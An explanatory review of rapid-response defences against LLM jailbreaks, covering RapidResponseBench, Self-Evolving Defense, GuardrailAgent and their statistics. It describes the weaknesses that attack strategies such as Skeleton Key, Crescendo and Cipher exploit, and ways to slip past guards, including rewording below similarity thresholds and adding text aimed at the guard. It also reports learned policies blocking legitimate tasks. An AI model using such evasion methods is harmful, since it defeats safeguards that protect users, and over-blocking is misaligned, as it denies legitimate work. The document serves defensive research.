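A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that a program compares with text character by character. For example, a pattern for two capital letters followed by six digits would find every order number in that form. In the Regex method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tries to write a pattern for every observed jailbreak and every variant.

A program tests each pattern on the attack and on known harmless prompts. It returns the pattern to the model with an explanation if the pattern is invalid, runs too slowly, misses the attack or matches a harmless prompt. The model has up to five attempts. The system stores every pattern that passes and blocks any message that matches one.

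Patterns need very little computing, and the developer can read and delete them one by one. They work well when attackers copy a prompt and change only the request, because the copied part still matches. A paraphrase or translation may contain none of the text that the pattern matches. Encoded text is especially difficult because a pattern can detect a long run of numbers but cannot decode it, so it cannot tell a hidden request from a column of sales figures. The test on harmless prompts would catch this mistake only if one of them contained a similar run of numbers.

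### Embedding

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Peng and colleagues used a small public one, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and left it unchanged. They trained only a logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes the list e(x) for a prompt x and computes the probability of an attack:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e(x) + b))).

The update consists of learning the weights w, one for each number in the list, and the constant b. When a message arrives, the system computes its embedding and then p(x), and blocks the message if p(x) is above a cut-off.

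To protect legitimate users, Peng and colleagues gave each harmless prompt five times the weight of an attack. Apart from any extra terms that keep the weights small, training minimises

L = −Σ log p(x) over attacks − 5 · Σ log(1 − p(x)) over harmless prompts.

A confident mistake on a harmless prompt therefore counts as much as five such mistakes on attacks. With a 50% cut-off, the system blocks a prompt only if the odds that it is an attack are at least about five to one, which is an unweighted probability of about 83%.

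Because the lists reflect meaning, the classifier can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the original attack. But it has to separate all attack families from all harmless prompts with one flat boundary. It also depends on what the embedding model already represents, and that model probably captures little of the meaning of an enciphered message.

The model also cuts off long inputs. By default, it drops everything after 256 word pieces, or somewhat fewer than 256 words, according to the model card that luciancap001 quotes in another forum thread, *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*. A request in the tenth message of a long conversation may therefore have no effect on the result unless the developer processes the conversation in parts.

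### Guard Few-shot

A guard built on a language model can take instructions in its prompt. *Llama Guard* (2023) tested its guard with a prompt that described the categories of harm but contained no examples. Guard Few-shot adds examples that resemble the message under review.

The system stores every observed attack and variant along with its embedding. For a new message with embedding u, it computes the cosine similarity to each stored embedding v,

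cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It then puts the five most similar attacks into the guard's prompt, and the guard classifies the message. The developer doesn't have to train anything, and can add or withdraw an example by editing the list. In return, every message requires a search, and the guard has a longer prompt to process. The list contains only attacks, so even a harmless message arrives with five of them beside it, which may push the guard towards blocking.

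If the search finds relevant examples, the guard can apply them to an attack with different wording or a different request. If a new disguise makes the message look unlike anything in the list, the five examples won't help much. The embedding model's length limit also applies here.

Rewording an attack to avoid the search may also make the attack less effective. *GuardrailAgent* describes a defence that also looks up similar known attacks. In one test, researchers reworded 1,440 jailbreaks to fall below the defence's similarity threshold. Only 20 (1.4%) then worked on the target model, compared with 4.9% in their original wording, possibly because the rewording removed some of what made them effective. This is only indirect evidence for Guard Few-shot, where the search decides which examples the guard receives, because GuardrailAgent does more than search for similar attacks.

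### Defense Prompt

Defense Prompt changes the message that reaches the target model and relies on that model to refuse. For each attack and variant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a short suffix to remind the target model of its principles and prompt it to consider the request carefully. The suffix must not simply be an instruction to refuse.

The program adds the suffix to the attack and to a harmless prompt, and passes both to the target model. The suffix is acceptable if the model refuses the attack but answers the harmless prompt. Otherwise Claude reads the model's answers and revises the suffix, for up to five rounds. The system stores the successful suffixes. When a new message arrives, the system selects a suffix based on the message's similarity to the stored attacks and appends it.

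The target model is often more capable than the guard. If it can decode a cipher well enough to answer the hidden question, it may also recognise that the question is harmful once it is reminded to check. A general reminder may therefore help against attacks quite different from the one that prompted it. But the method relies on the same safety training that the jailbreak has already overcome, and a suffix that works on one model may fail on its successor. A suffix can also make the model answer harmless questions more guardedly without refusing them, which the benign refusal rate does not measure.

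### How separate rules add up

A fine-tuned guard has a single cut-off, which the developer can reset after each update to keep the total refusal rate steady. Regex has no such control, so each new pattern adds its own mistakes to those of the old patterns, which remain in force.

Suppose each rule wrongly blocks a share f of harmless messages. A harmless message passes one rule with probability 1 − f, and passes k independent rules with probability (1 − f)^k. The combined false positive rate is therefore

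1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 200 rules each wrongly block 0.01% of harmless messages, independently of one another, together they block 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. In a service that receives a million harmless messages a day, one rule blocks 100 of them and 200 rules block about 19,800. If these mistakes were spread randomly across messages, a user who sent 20 harmless messages would have about a one in three chance of having at least one blocked. In practice, the rules would probably block the same people repeatedly, such as programmers who paste in long pieces of code.

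Testing the rules one at a time does not prevent this. Peng and colleagues had about 6,000 harmless prompts to test against. A rule with a false positive rate of 0.01% has a 55% chance of matching none of them (0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55), so it would often pass the test. The Regex method could produce far more than 200 rules, since the model tries to write one for each of about 6,000 attacks. If 6,000 independent rules each had that false positive rate, together they would block 45% of harmless messages.

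Real rules are not independent. Many variants share phrases, so their patterns will often match the same harmless messages, and the combined rate will be lower than the 1.98% for independent rules. That figure is almost the worst possible, since the combined rate can range from 0.01%, if all 200 rules match exactly the same harmless messages, to 200 × 0.01% = 2%, if no two rules ever match the same one.

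False positives also add up across layers of defence. *CivicShield* (2026) uses mostly published literature to estimate the false positive rates of several layers around a government chatbot, one of them as low as 0.5%. If the layers acted independently and each could block a query, they would together refuse 7.8% of legitimate queries, which the paper calls unacceptable for a public service. In the proposed system, a flag from one layer raises the conversation's risk score without blocking it.

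Stacked safeguards can refuse more harmless prompts than such estimates suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards in combination. Measurements of each safeguard alone implied that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. Both rates are high partly because the test prompts resembled harmful ones. The gap may arise because one layer changes the text that the next receives, for example by adding instructions to it.

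A developer can instead set a limit for all the rules together. Splitting 1% among 200 independent rules leaves each with about 0.005%, and a rule that narrow will miss more attacks. When Karne held seven monitors to a joint limit of 1%, they let through 184 of the 344 softly worded requests, compared with 153 for the best monitor alone. Developers therefore need to remove rules as well as add them. A developer might use a pattern as a stopgap while retraining the guard on the attack and its variants, then delete the pattern once the new guard blocks the family without it.

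## How well did rapid response work in its first benchmark?

Peng and colleagues compared the five methods on RapidResponseBench, which they released with its code in 2024. Guard Fine-tuning did best. After training on one successful example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% on unseen variants. These figures are averages over three models that newer ones have since replaced, and nobody in the experiment tried to get around the updated guard.

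### The attacks and the systems under attack

The benchmark has six attack strategies from earlier research, none of which requires access to a model's internal values. Peng and colleagues also made a variant of each strategy to imitate an attacker who alters a method after a developer has blocked it.

| Strategy | Weakness it exploits | What changes in the unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Refusals depend on wording, so an attacking model rewrites a request until one version works | Sensitive words also appear in disguised form |
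| ReNeLLM | Models can overlook the harm in a request that forms part of a document they have to complete | The document is of a different type |
| Skeleton Key | Models may follow an instruction to attach a warning to harmful content instead of refusing | A second instruction also pushes the model to comply |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Models imitate a long series of examples in which an assistant complies | The series is longer |
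| Crescendo | Models can miss harm that a conversation approaches gradually | The user's messages are in code |
| Cipher | Models recognise danger less easily in encoded text | The code is a different one |

The researchers ran these attacks on three sets of 100 harmful requests, drawn at random from AdvBench, a published collection. The first set supplied the examples the defender could observe, the second tested the same strategies, and the third tested the variants. No request appears in more than one set, so a guard cannot do well just by memorizing topics.

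The three target models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, each with Llama Guard 2 screening its inputs. An attack succeeded only if it got past the guard and the target gave an answer that the judge, Llama 3 70B, labelled harmful. Peng and colleagues measured the benign refusal rate by sending user queries from WildChat to the same systems.

Many-shot jailbreaking never worked in its original form because Llama Guard 2 easily detected the harmful content in the attack's long series of examples. The researchers therefore added text aimed at the guard, which is a language model and tends to follow instructions. The modified attack got past the guard but still never succeeded on GPT-4o, so they left that combination out. The remaining 17 combinations of strategy and model give about 1,700 attempts in each test set.

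### What one example per strategy achieved

The abstract of the paper describes the same results as reductions by factors of more than 240 and more than 15. If r is the fraction by which the ASR fell, then

factor = ASR before / ASR after = 1 / (1 − r).

Attack success fell by 99.6% for the original strategies, a factor of 250, and by 93.6% for the variants, a factor of about 15.6. The first factor is very sensitive to rounding, since a reduction that rounds to 99.6% could mean a factor anywhere from 222 to 286, while the second barely changes. The remaining success rate was 0.4% of the starting rate for the original strategies and 6.4% for the variants, a proportion about 16 times as large.

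Peng and colleagues also tested up to 25 examples per strategy. The attack success rate generally fell as the number of examples grew, though some methods improved more than others. Guard Fine-tuning achieved most of its reduction on the observed strategies with a single example of each, so more examples helped little there.

### How the five methods compared

Regex was the only other method that learned the observed strategies efficiently from one example, cutting their attack success rate by a factor of more than 15. However, it lost much more of its effectiveness on the unseen variants than Guard Fine-tuning did.

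This is probably because patterns match only text that attacks share. ReNeLLM, for example, surrounds each request with a similar document, but its variant uses another type of document, so the matching text may be gone. Changing the code used in encoded messages has the same effect. The Skeleton Key variant should be easier for a pattern to catch because it keeps the original instruction and adds another. Regex may also have benefited from the text that the researchers added to many-shot attacks to get past the guard, because that text was the same in every message.

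Embedding also did worse on the variants. Guard Few-shot held up better than either, although it did not match Guard Fine-tuning. Anthropic researchers also chose fine-tuning over prompting for the guards in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which they trained on synthetic data. They first had outside red teams test prompted classifiers, but switched because training let them fix weaknesses systematically and could make the classifiers cheaper to run.

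Defense Prompt sometimes did better on the variants than on the original strategies. A variant with several disguises may be harder for the target model to interpret and could therefore fail more often whatever the defence, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that Defense Prompt generalised unusually well. The general wording of the suffixes may also have helped.

All five methods raised the refusal rate on harmless WildChat queries, though Peng and colleagues consider the increases acceptable. Guard Fine-tuning's increase was minimal, which is not surprising because the researchers had calibrated its cut-off on the training prompts.

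### How much the generated variants helped

To measure how much jailbreak proliferation contributed, the researchers varied the number of proliferation attempts per strategy from 0 to 1,000, while still giving the defender one real example of each strategy. With Guard Fine-tuning, the average ASR across observed strategies and unseen variants combined fell from 12% without proliferation to about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts per strategy.

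When there were fewer variants, Peng and colleagues repeated the available attacks until the dataset was as large as before, so the guard took the same number of training steps. Without proliferation, it trained on the same few attacks hundreds of times. The improvement from proliferation must therefore have come from the variety of the new attacks.

The other methods gained less. Regex and Embedding roughly halved their ASR. Defense Prompt started ahead of Regex and Guard Fine-tuning but hardly improved with more variants and ended up behind them. A developer who needed a defence before generating any variants might therefore start with Defense Prompt and switch to Guard Fine-tuning later.

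The 1.3% figure also gives a rough idea of the rates behind the percentage reductions. Suppose that the original strategies and the variants had the same ASR, x, before the update. Afterwards the rates would be 0.004x and 0.064x, and

(0.004x + 0.064x) / 2 = 1.3%, so x ≈ 38%.

On this assumption, the observed strategies would still succeed in about 0.15% of attempts and the variants in about 2.4%. The second figure is an average over six variants, so each could work about 2.4% of the time, or one could work 14% of the time and the others never. An attacker would choose the one that works, so a developer needs the results for each strategy as well as the average. Peng and colleagues plot each strategy separately.

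The number of variants mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote them. The researchers tried models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters and ranked them by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest cut Guard Fine-tuning's ASR by about 40%, for example from 2% to 1.2%, but at least one more capable model did no better than a less capable one. The other defences barely benefited from stronger models.

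A model's general knowledge score is a weak guide to whether it will write good attacks. Peng and colleagues suggest that the results may also depend on how diverse the variants are, how closely the model resembles the one that wrote the original attacks, and how easily its safety training can be overcome. Safety training can be an obstacle for defenders. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that GPT and Claude models refused to write the variants, so the team used Google's Gemini models, which have adjustable safety filters.

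### Variants chosen by the defenders

The benchmark's unseen variants test what happens when attackers change a method, but the researchers who tested the defences also chose the changes. Some changes are small, such as lengthening a series of examples, which is still the same kind of attack. Once Llama Guard 2's length limit applies, the guard may receive much the same text from the longer and shorter versions. A new code, however, changes nearly every character of the message. An average over such different changes does not predict how the guard would respond to the next one.

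Evidence from other detectors suggests that detection depends heavily on how much a new jailbreak differs from those in the training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) removed one type of jailbreak at a time from a classifier's training data and tested whether the classifier could still recognise it. The more a type differed from the others, the less likely the classifier was to detect it.

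*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports a similar limit for a continuously retrained detector. The test used 2,800 prompts made with two automated attack methods that were new to the detector, and about three quarters of the prompts obtained harmful answers. A separate monitor, which is designed to isolate the adversarial part of a message, caught four times as many of these attacks as the detector, but still missed some, particularly when part of the message was nonsensical. By contrast, every variant in RapidResponseBench is related to a strategy that the guard has trained on. The 93.6% reduction therefore applies to altered versions of known attacks and gives no reason to expect the same against a new family.

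The variants also stayed the same throughout the test. In PAIR and Crescendo, an attacking model reads the target's replies and revises its next message, so an attacker using either against an updated guard could adapt to the new refusals. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works might design attacks to evade it, and call for research on the problem.

RapidResponseBench measures how many examples a defender needs, but not how long it takes to find them, retrain the guard and test the update. The defender also learns all six attack strategies in a single update. In a deployed system, they would arrive one after another, and each retraining could weaken what the guard had learned earlier.

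### Errors by the judge

Peng and colleagues treated the judge's labels as correct, but automated judges make mistakes. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes a request about physical assault that a model answered by writing about assault on the internet. The answer was harmful but did not help with the request, and earlier evaluation methods would have counted it as a successful jailbreak.

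Such errors affect the absolute ASR more than the factor by which it falls. For a guard that screens inputs,

measured ASR = g × m,

where g is the share of attacks that get past the guard and m is the share of the resulting answers that the judge labels as harmful. Suppose that g falls from 50% to 1%, and that m is 80% according to an accurate judge but 90% according to a lenient one. The accurate judge would find that the ASR fell from 40% to 0.8%, and the lenient judge from 45% to 0.9%. Both give a factor of 50.

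The errors cancel only if m is the same before and after the update. m could change because the attacks that still get through may be the most heavily disguised, and those could produce vaguer or more confused answers. A judge that counts any harmful text as a success would then overstate the remaining risk, while one that misses disguised answers would understate it. Defense Prompt's results depend more directly on the judge because it works by changing the answers.

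Language models can also respond differently to the same prompt. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), researchers generated ten answers to each jailbreak prompt and scored how harmful they were. For most prompts, all ten answers received the same score, but for nearly one in five, the scores ranged from the minimum to the maximum. A test that samples one answer per attack can give a reasonable average, but an attacker can send the same prompt ten times and needs only one useful answer. This matters most for attacks that get past the guard, because the guard would normally block the others each time they were sent.

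### What zero successes in 100 attempts means

Each strategy had 100 test requests per model. If none of the 100 attacks succeeds, the measured ASR is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. With a true rate of p and independent attempts, the probability of no successes is (1 − p)^100. To find the highest rate that the result does not rule out at the usual 95% confidence level, set this probability to 5%:

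(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

A guard that blocked every test attack could therefore still let through about three in 100. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 23 independent attempts. In general, n attempts without a success leave an upper limit of about 3/n. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts, all unsuccessful.

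Combining the strategies and models gives a larger sample of about 1,700 attempts. If all of them had failed, the upper limit for the average ASR would be about 0.18%. But the attempts are not fully independent, because the six strategies share the same 100 requests, and one strategy could still have a higher ASR than the average.

The 240-fold reduction is also less certain than it appears, because so few attacks succeeded after the update. If the ASR was about 38% before the update, as estimated above, roughly 650 of the 1,700 attacks succeeded, and a 240-fold reduction would leave two or three. Two successes would be a 325-fold reduction, three a 217-fold reduction and four a 163-fold reduction, so a couple of mistakes by the judge could change the result considerably. Whichever figure is right, Guard Fine-tuning stopped nearly all attacks of the observed kind.

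The estimate for the variants is based on more cases. A 2.4% rate in 1,700 attempts is about 40 successes, so one more or fewer would hardly change the factor of 15. The main uncertainty in this estimate is whether the chosen variants resemble those real attackers would use.

### Later tests

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a full replication of the benchmark or repeated its few-example test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up, by Huang and colleagues, used newer models with the original attack data for PAIR, Cipher and Crescendo. They generated attack variants with Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 and retrained the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4.

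Their defender had 300 examples of each strategy, far more than a few, from which the Gemini models produced about 3,000 variants. The training set also contained 3,000 harmless WildChat prompts. Training continued until the guard reached at least 90% accuracy on each strategy in a validation set. The experiment shows that the procedure works with a newer guard and newer models for writing variants, but not that one example per strategy would still be enough.

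Huang and colleagues mainly studied whether attackers could corrupt the training data. They found that manipulating as little as 1% of it could make the updated guard block harmless messages or miss attacks. For comparison, they also tested a guard trained on clean data. When unrelated text was added to the messages, this guard missed none of the 150 PAIR attacks and 6% of plain harmful requests. With a sample that small, the true miss rate for PAIR attacks could still be about 2%. These figures are not directly comparable with the original ASRs, because they count harmful messages the guard missed, whether or not a target model then gave a harmful answer.

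The original refusal test had a weakness, which was that it used the same collection of harmless prompts for training and testing. Huang and colleagues tested their clean guards on four sets of harmless prompts: two from WildChat, one from another collection of real conversations, and one from a set of safe instructions. The guards wrongly blocked between 0.8% and 3.2% of each set. This is some evidence that retraining on WildChat did not make the guard block a large share of harmless messages from elsewhere, though at these rates a service with a million harmless messages a day would wrongly block between 8,000 and 32,000 of them.

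Other work supports the general claim that detectors can learn an attack from a few examples. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested detectors for models that accept both images and text. It gave them 0 to 50 conversations that begin harmlessly and become more malicious, then tested them on 100 others from the same set, repeating each test five times. The detectors failed without examples but improved dramatically with five to ten, and they remained reliable on the original test data. Yang and colleagues also reported that AdaptiveGuard learned quickly. Both studies used different detectors and attacks from those in RapidResponseBench, so they make its findings more plausible but don't confirm its numbers.

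A repeat of the benchmark would probably need new attacks as well as new models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* points out that most guard benchmarks stay the same while new jailbreak techniques keep appearing, so a guard with a good score may fail against later threats. The paper tests its own guard on three new jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content that the guard did not yet cover, all of which emerged while it was in use.

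## Does the defence hold when attackers change their methods?

An attacker whose jailbreak no longer works can reword it, change the strategy or switch to a different family of attacks. For example, if the blocked jailbreak hid a harmful request in a short story, the attacker could write a new plot and characters, or change the strategy by spreading the story over several messages. An attack from a different family, such as one that encodes the request, exploits a different weakness and may have nothing in common with the stories in the guard's training data.

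A defence can do very well against new wording and still fail against new families. A guard learns the features that its examples share, and those features often survive when an attacker changes only the words. The examples contain little information about weaknesses they do not exploit. Suppose an update cuts the ASR of reworded attacks from 40% to 1% but leaves new families at 40%. If 95% of the attacks in a test are reworded ones, the measured ASR is

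0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 3%.

Attackers who then switched to new families would still succeed 40% of the time. Peng and colleagues' benchmark does not cover this case, because its unseen variants are altered strategies.

Tests also differ in how much the attacker knows. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the model, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the defence, attackers who know it exists but not which rule it applies, and attackers who know the rule and can refine their prompts against it. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they test the defence only against unaware attackers. The paper does not claim that the defence is robust against attackers who know the rule.

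Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can make it look much stronger than it is. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Against attacks prepared in advance, the guard cut the attack success rate (ASR) on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, from 25.6% to 8.2%. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that revises its prompts after reading the model's replies, the ASR was 97.9% with the guard and 98.0% without it. The two tests used different attack methods, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. But research has generally found that attackers can bypass a fixed defence when they can observe it and adjust to it.

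### How Self-Evolving Defense turns failures into policies

Le and colleagues' own defence, Self-Evolving Defense (SED), learns from the model's failures. It keeps a library of written security policies and adds the relevant ones to the model's instructions before each task, without changing the model's weights. SED is meant for agents, models that can use tools such as email or a code editor. Le and colleagues therefore also tested it against insecure code and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

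A judge reviews each episode, which is one complete task from the user's request to the final answer, including any tool use. In the experiments, the judge was the same language model that did the task, called separately with different instructions. If the judge finds no harm, SED stores nothing. If it finds harm, it describes the harm, explains how it happened and quotes the evidence. SED saves this record, and a language model called the synthesiser uses it to write up to three policies.

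Each policy has six parts, p = (n, d, σ, D, R, h):

- n, a name
- d, a description of the vulnerability
- σ, the scope, which sets out when the policy applies
- D, a list of signs to look for
- R, a list of responses
- h, a note on how the failure caused harm.

One policy learned on HarmBench covers requests that give the model a fictional persona with no content rules. The policy is to reject the persona but help with any harmless task in the request. SED retrieved this policy 303 times and counted 289 of those uses as successes.

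SED arranges the policies in a tree, with general rules above specific ones. For each new policy, it finds the five existing policies with the most similar names. If none is similar enough, the new policy starts a new branch. Otherwise a language model decides whether to merge it with an existing policy, place it above a more specific one, start a new branch or group it with related policies. After grouping policies, the model rewrites the general rule above them if it doesn't already cover them all. For example, policies on fictional personas and on fictional experts might come under a general rule about using role-play to override safety guidelines. Le and colleagues intend the general rule to catch variants that the specific ones miss.

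When a request x arrives, SED compares it with the text of each policy p:

s(x, p) = cos(φ(x), φ(body(p))),

where φ is an embedding model and cos is the cosine similarity. Starting with the most similar, SED selects up to three policies, but no more than two from the same group, and adds the nearest general rule above each. The limit stops one large group from taking every place. The accompanying instructions warn the model that a fictional setting or coded language is not in itself a reason to refuse.

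The researchers express the aim of the system as

minimise (1/T) Σ yₜ, subject to average utility ≥ (1 − δ) · U₀.

Here T is the number of episodes, and yₜ is 1 if the judge finds episode t harmful and 0 otherwise. Utility measures success on legitimate tasks, U₀ is the undefended agent's utility, and δ is the largest acceptable relative loss. The published update procedure doesn't check utility, so a developer has to measure it separately.

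SED writes a policy after the harmful episode has ended, so the policy can help only with later tasks. It is unclear how many harmful episodes SED needs before it writes one, because the paper's list of settings gives one episode in one place and a batch of five in another.

### Adaptive attacks on three models

Le and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on HarmBench. AutoDAN-Turbo builds its own library of attack strategies as it runs. X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to hold conversations over many messages. Each of the three AutoDAN-Turbo runs covered 320 harmful requests, with a budget of 50 queries per request. X-Teaming also had a fixed budget per request, but the paper does not give its size.

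The comparison included four other defences: Llama Guard 3; SafeHarbor, which retrieves safety rules from a prepared memory; GuardAgent, which uses a second model to check each action; and DRIFT, which was designed for prompt injection. The table shows the ASR with no defence, with whichever of the four did best, and with SED.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Best other defence | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
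| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% (DRIFT) | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% (SafeHarbor) | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% (SafeHarbor) | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% (SafeHarbor) | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% (SafeHarbor) | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% (SafeHarbor) | 10.5% |

SED had the lowest attack success rate in every row, but its advantage was much larger on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that was easiest to attack. On Kimi K3, SED beat SafeHarbor by 1.8 percentage points against AutoDAN-Turbo, or about six of the 320 requests, which could easily be due to chance. The two defences were similarly close on GLM-5.2 under X-Teaming.

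These rates include successes from the start of each run, when the library was still empty. Even so, 7% to 18% of harmful requests eventually succeeded, which would be a serious failure rate for the most dangerous information.

SED also made attacks more expensive. In one series of 100 requests to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 without a defence, after an average of 4.1 rounds each. Against SED it succeeded on 10, after an average of 10.9 rounds. If every failed request used the full budget of 50 rounds, the number of rounds per success was

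- without a defence: (98 × 4.1 + 2 × 50) / 98 ≈ 5
- with SED: (10 × 10.9 + 90 × 50) / 10 ≈ 461.

The cost was probably higher still later in the series, since several of the ten successes came before SED had learned much.

Both attacking programs worked only from the agent's replies. An attacker who could read the policies and search for gaps would be a harder test, closer to *AlcaTRAz*'s worst case. Le and colleagues also don't report whether policies learned from one attack would stop the other. They acknowledge that SED may do worse on attacks very different from past failures, because it may have no relevant policy to retrieve.

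Retrieving the right policy does not always stop an attack. In one X-Teaming test, the model said it would refuse, then gave an example that closely matched the database attack it was supposed to withhold.

### What the memory adds and what it costs

To measure what each part of SED contributes, Le and colleagues added the parts one at a time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Version | ASR, AutoDAN-Turbo | ASR, X-Teaming |
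|---|---|---|
| No memory | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Recall of past successful attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% |
| Recall and written policies | 28.1% | 14.0% |
| Full SED, with policies in a tree | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Recalling past attacks accounted for about 70% of the total reduction in attack success. Writing policies and arranging them in a tree then removed roughly 60% of the remaining successful attacks. The judge's ability to recognise harm does not explain the gains by itself, because GuardAgent used the same model to check actions and still had attack success rates of 87.8% and 47.4%.

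Another experiment tested whether SED has to keep learning. X-Teaming attacked GLM-5.2 in a single long series, and the researchers froze one copy of the library after the first 100 requests. The cumulative ASR was 23.4% without a defence, 13.4% with the frozen library and 9.4% with continued updates, so the early policies provided 10 of the 14 points of improvement. The other four points are only modest evidence that later updates help, because they come from one series and the undefended rate in that series was well above the 15.6% in the main results for the same model and attack.

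The defence's effect on legitimate users varied with the type of task. With policies learned from real attacks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 96.0% of 250 harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks, compared with 97.6% without the policies, a difference of four refusals. On harmless tasks that required several steps and tools, a frozen library lowered the average score from 66.9% to 64.7% and raised the refusal rate from zero to 5.1%.

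When SED kept learning during the harmless multi-step tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%. Some of these tasks had a legitimate goal but included a step that would be harmful in isolation. The judge labelled those episodes harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar legitimate tasks, even though no attacker was involved. Freezing the library would prevent this but would also lose the protection of later updates.

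The judge also has to read every episode. In one series of coding tasks, it reviewed 1,424 episodes and found 96 harmful ones, from which SED produced 23 policies. Le and colleagues estimate that the whole learning process takes roughly as much work as reading each episode once more. The review happens after the task, so it does not delay the user.

### GuardrailAgent's knowledge bases

*GuardrailAgent* describes another defence that updates its memory instead of its model's weights. SED relies on the protected model to follow the policies, whereas GuardrailAgent uses separate agents to screen prompts and responses. In the main experiments, its three knowledge bases held about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, summaries of 30 research papers on attack strategies, and about 900 harmful responses obtained with jailbreaks.

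The input agent first compares a new prompt with the stored jailbreaks. If it finds no close match, it checks whether the prompt fits any strategy in the summaries. When a prompt passes both checks, the target model responds, and the output agent compares the response with the stored harmful ones. Screening took an average of 6.8 seconds for the prompt and 3.6 seconds for the response, long enough for users of a chat service to notice.

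GuardrailAgent collects published jailbreaks and papers, so it can prepare for an attack that nobody has yet tried on the service. SED can do this only if the developer supplies a library built from earlier attacks. When GuardrailAgent's input agent misses a jailbreak but its output agent catches the response, the system also adds the prompt to its collection. Unlike SED, it doesn't write a general rule from the prompt. Its strategy summaries come only from published work.

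This feedback works only when the output agent detects the failure. In a test on jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses from ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model, the input agent missed 13.7%. The output agent caught only 15.9% of those, so the system would have learned nothing from about five in six of them. SED depends on its judge in the same way, but Le and colleagues do not report how many harmful episodes the judge misses.

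In a test of the feedback on unfamiliar attacks, GuardrailAgent started with no stored knowledge for its input agent. It detected 3.3% of jailbreaks at first and 80.0% after about 90 prompts, averaged over three runs. The attacks were unfamiliar only at the start, because the stored knowledge soon included other examples from the same families.

After seeing a few examples, the system detected nearly all attacks built on fixed templates, since their wording hardly changes. It did much worse on PAIR and TAP, two related methods in which an attacking model keeps revising its prompts. Even when all three knowledge bases were filled and included papers on both methods, it detected only 70% to 77% of PAIR attacks and 78% to 91% of TAP attacks, depending on the target model.

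GuardrailAgent's main result, a 93.1% detection rate for prompts, also comes largely from strategies that its knowledge bases already covered. The researchers tested it on ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which they chose for their weak built-in protection. SED's adaptive tests are stronger evidence because they used newer models and attackers who responded to the defended system. The two systems' percentages are not comparable because a prompt that GuardrailAgent fails to detect may still fail to jailbreak the model.

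The defence in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) also stores written rules, but it separates an attack's method from its topic more strictly. A classifier labels each request as benign or by its attack method, such as nested role-play. If a request fits no existing label and the model gives a harmful answer, the system creates a new label and a rule of the form "if the request uses this method, then respond in this way". One rule should therefore cover a whole attack family.

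### Attackers who learn from blocks

The AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming results show that attackers can use a defended system's replies to find what works. Le and colleagues respond by making the defence learn too, so that a successful prompt is less likely to work again.

*DARWIN* proposes practising against such an attacker before deployment or between updates. Its attacking program keeps a pool of strategies and, after a failed attempt, uses a table of probabilities to choose the next one. The guard trains on the resulting attacks, and the program then attacks the updated guard. Unlike SED, DARWIN changes the guard's weights. This practice can reveal weaknesses before a real attacker finds them, but only those the attacking program can discover.

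GuardrailAgent's developers tested attacks aimed at the guard itself. In the rewording test described earlier, 232 of the 1,440 prompts no longer matched the jailbreaks stored in one knowledge base, but the strategy summaries in the other helped the input agent stop all but 48 of those. The attacker in this test tried only to avoid matching stored prompts. A stronger attacker would also try to keep the jailbreak effective and avoid matching the summaries.

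In another test, the developers added instructions to the jailbreaks to make the input agent unsure of its verdict. The most effective version lowered the detection rate from 93.1% to 85.9%, roughly doubling the share of missed prompts. The developers attribute the drop to the added text damaging the original jailbreak, not to the agent being manipulated. They do not report how many of the missed prompts still worked on the target model, so it is unclear how much this method would help an attacker.

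### Jailbreaks that attackers keep private

An attacker might avoid publishing a jailbreak and use it rarely, to delay the update that would block it. None of these studies measured how often this happens or how well it works.

SED's review of every episode could uncover a private jailbreak, if the judge recognised the harm. If the judge detects each successful use with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that n uses all go unnoticed is

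(1 − q)ⁿ.

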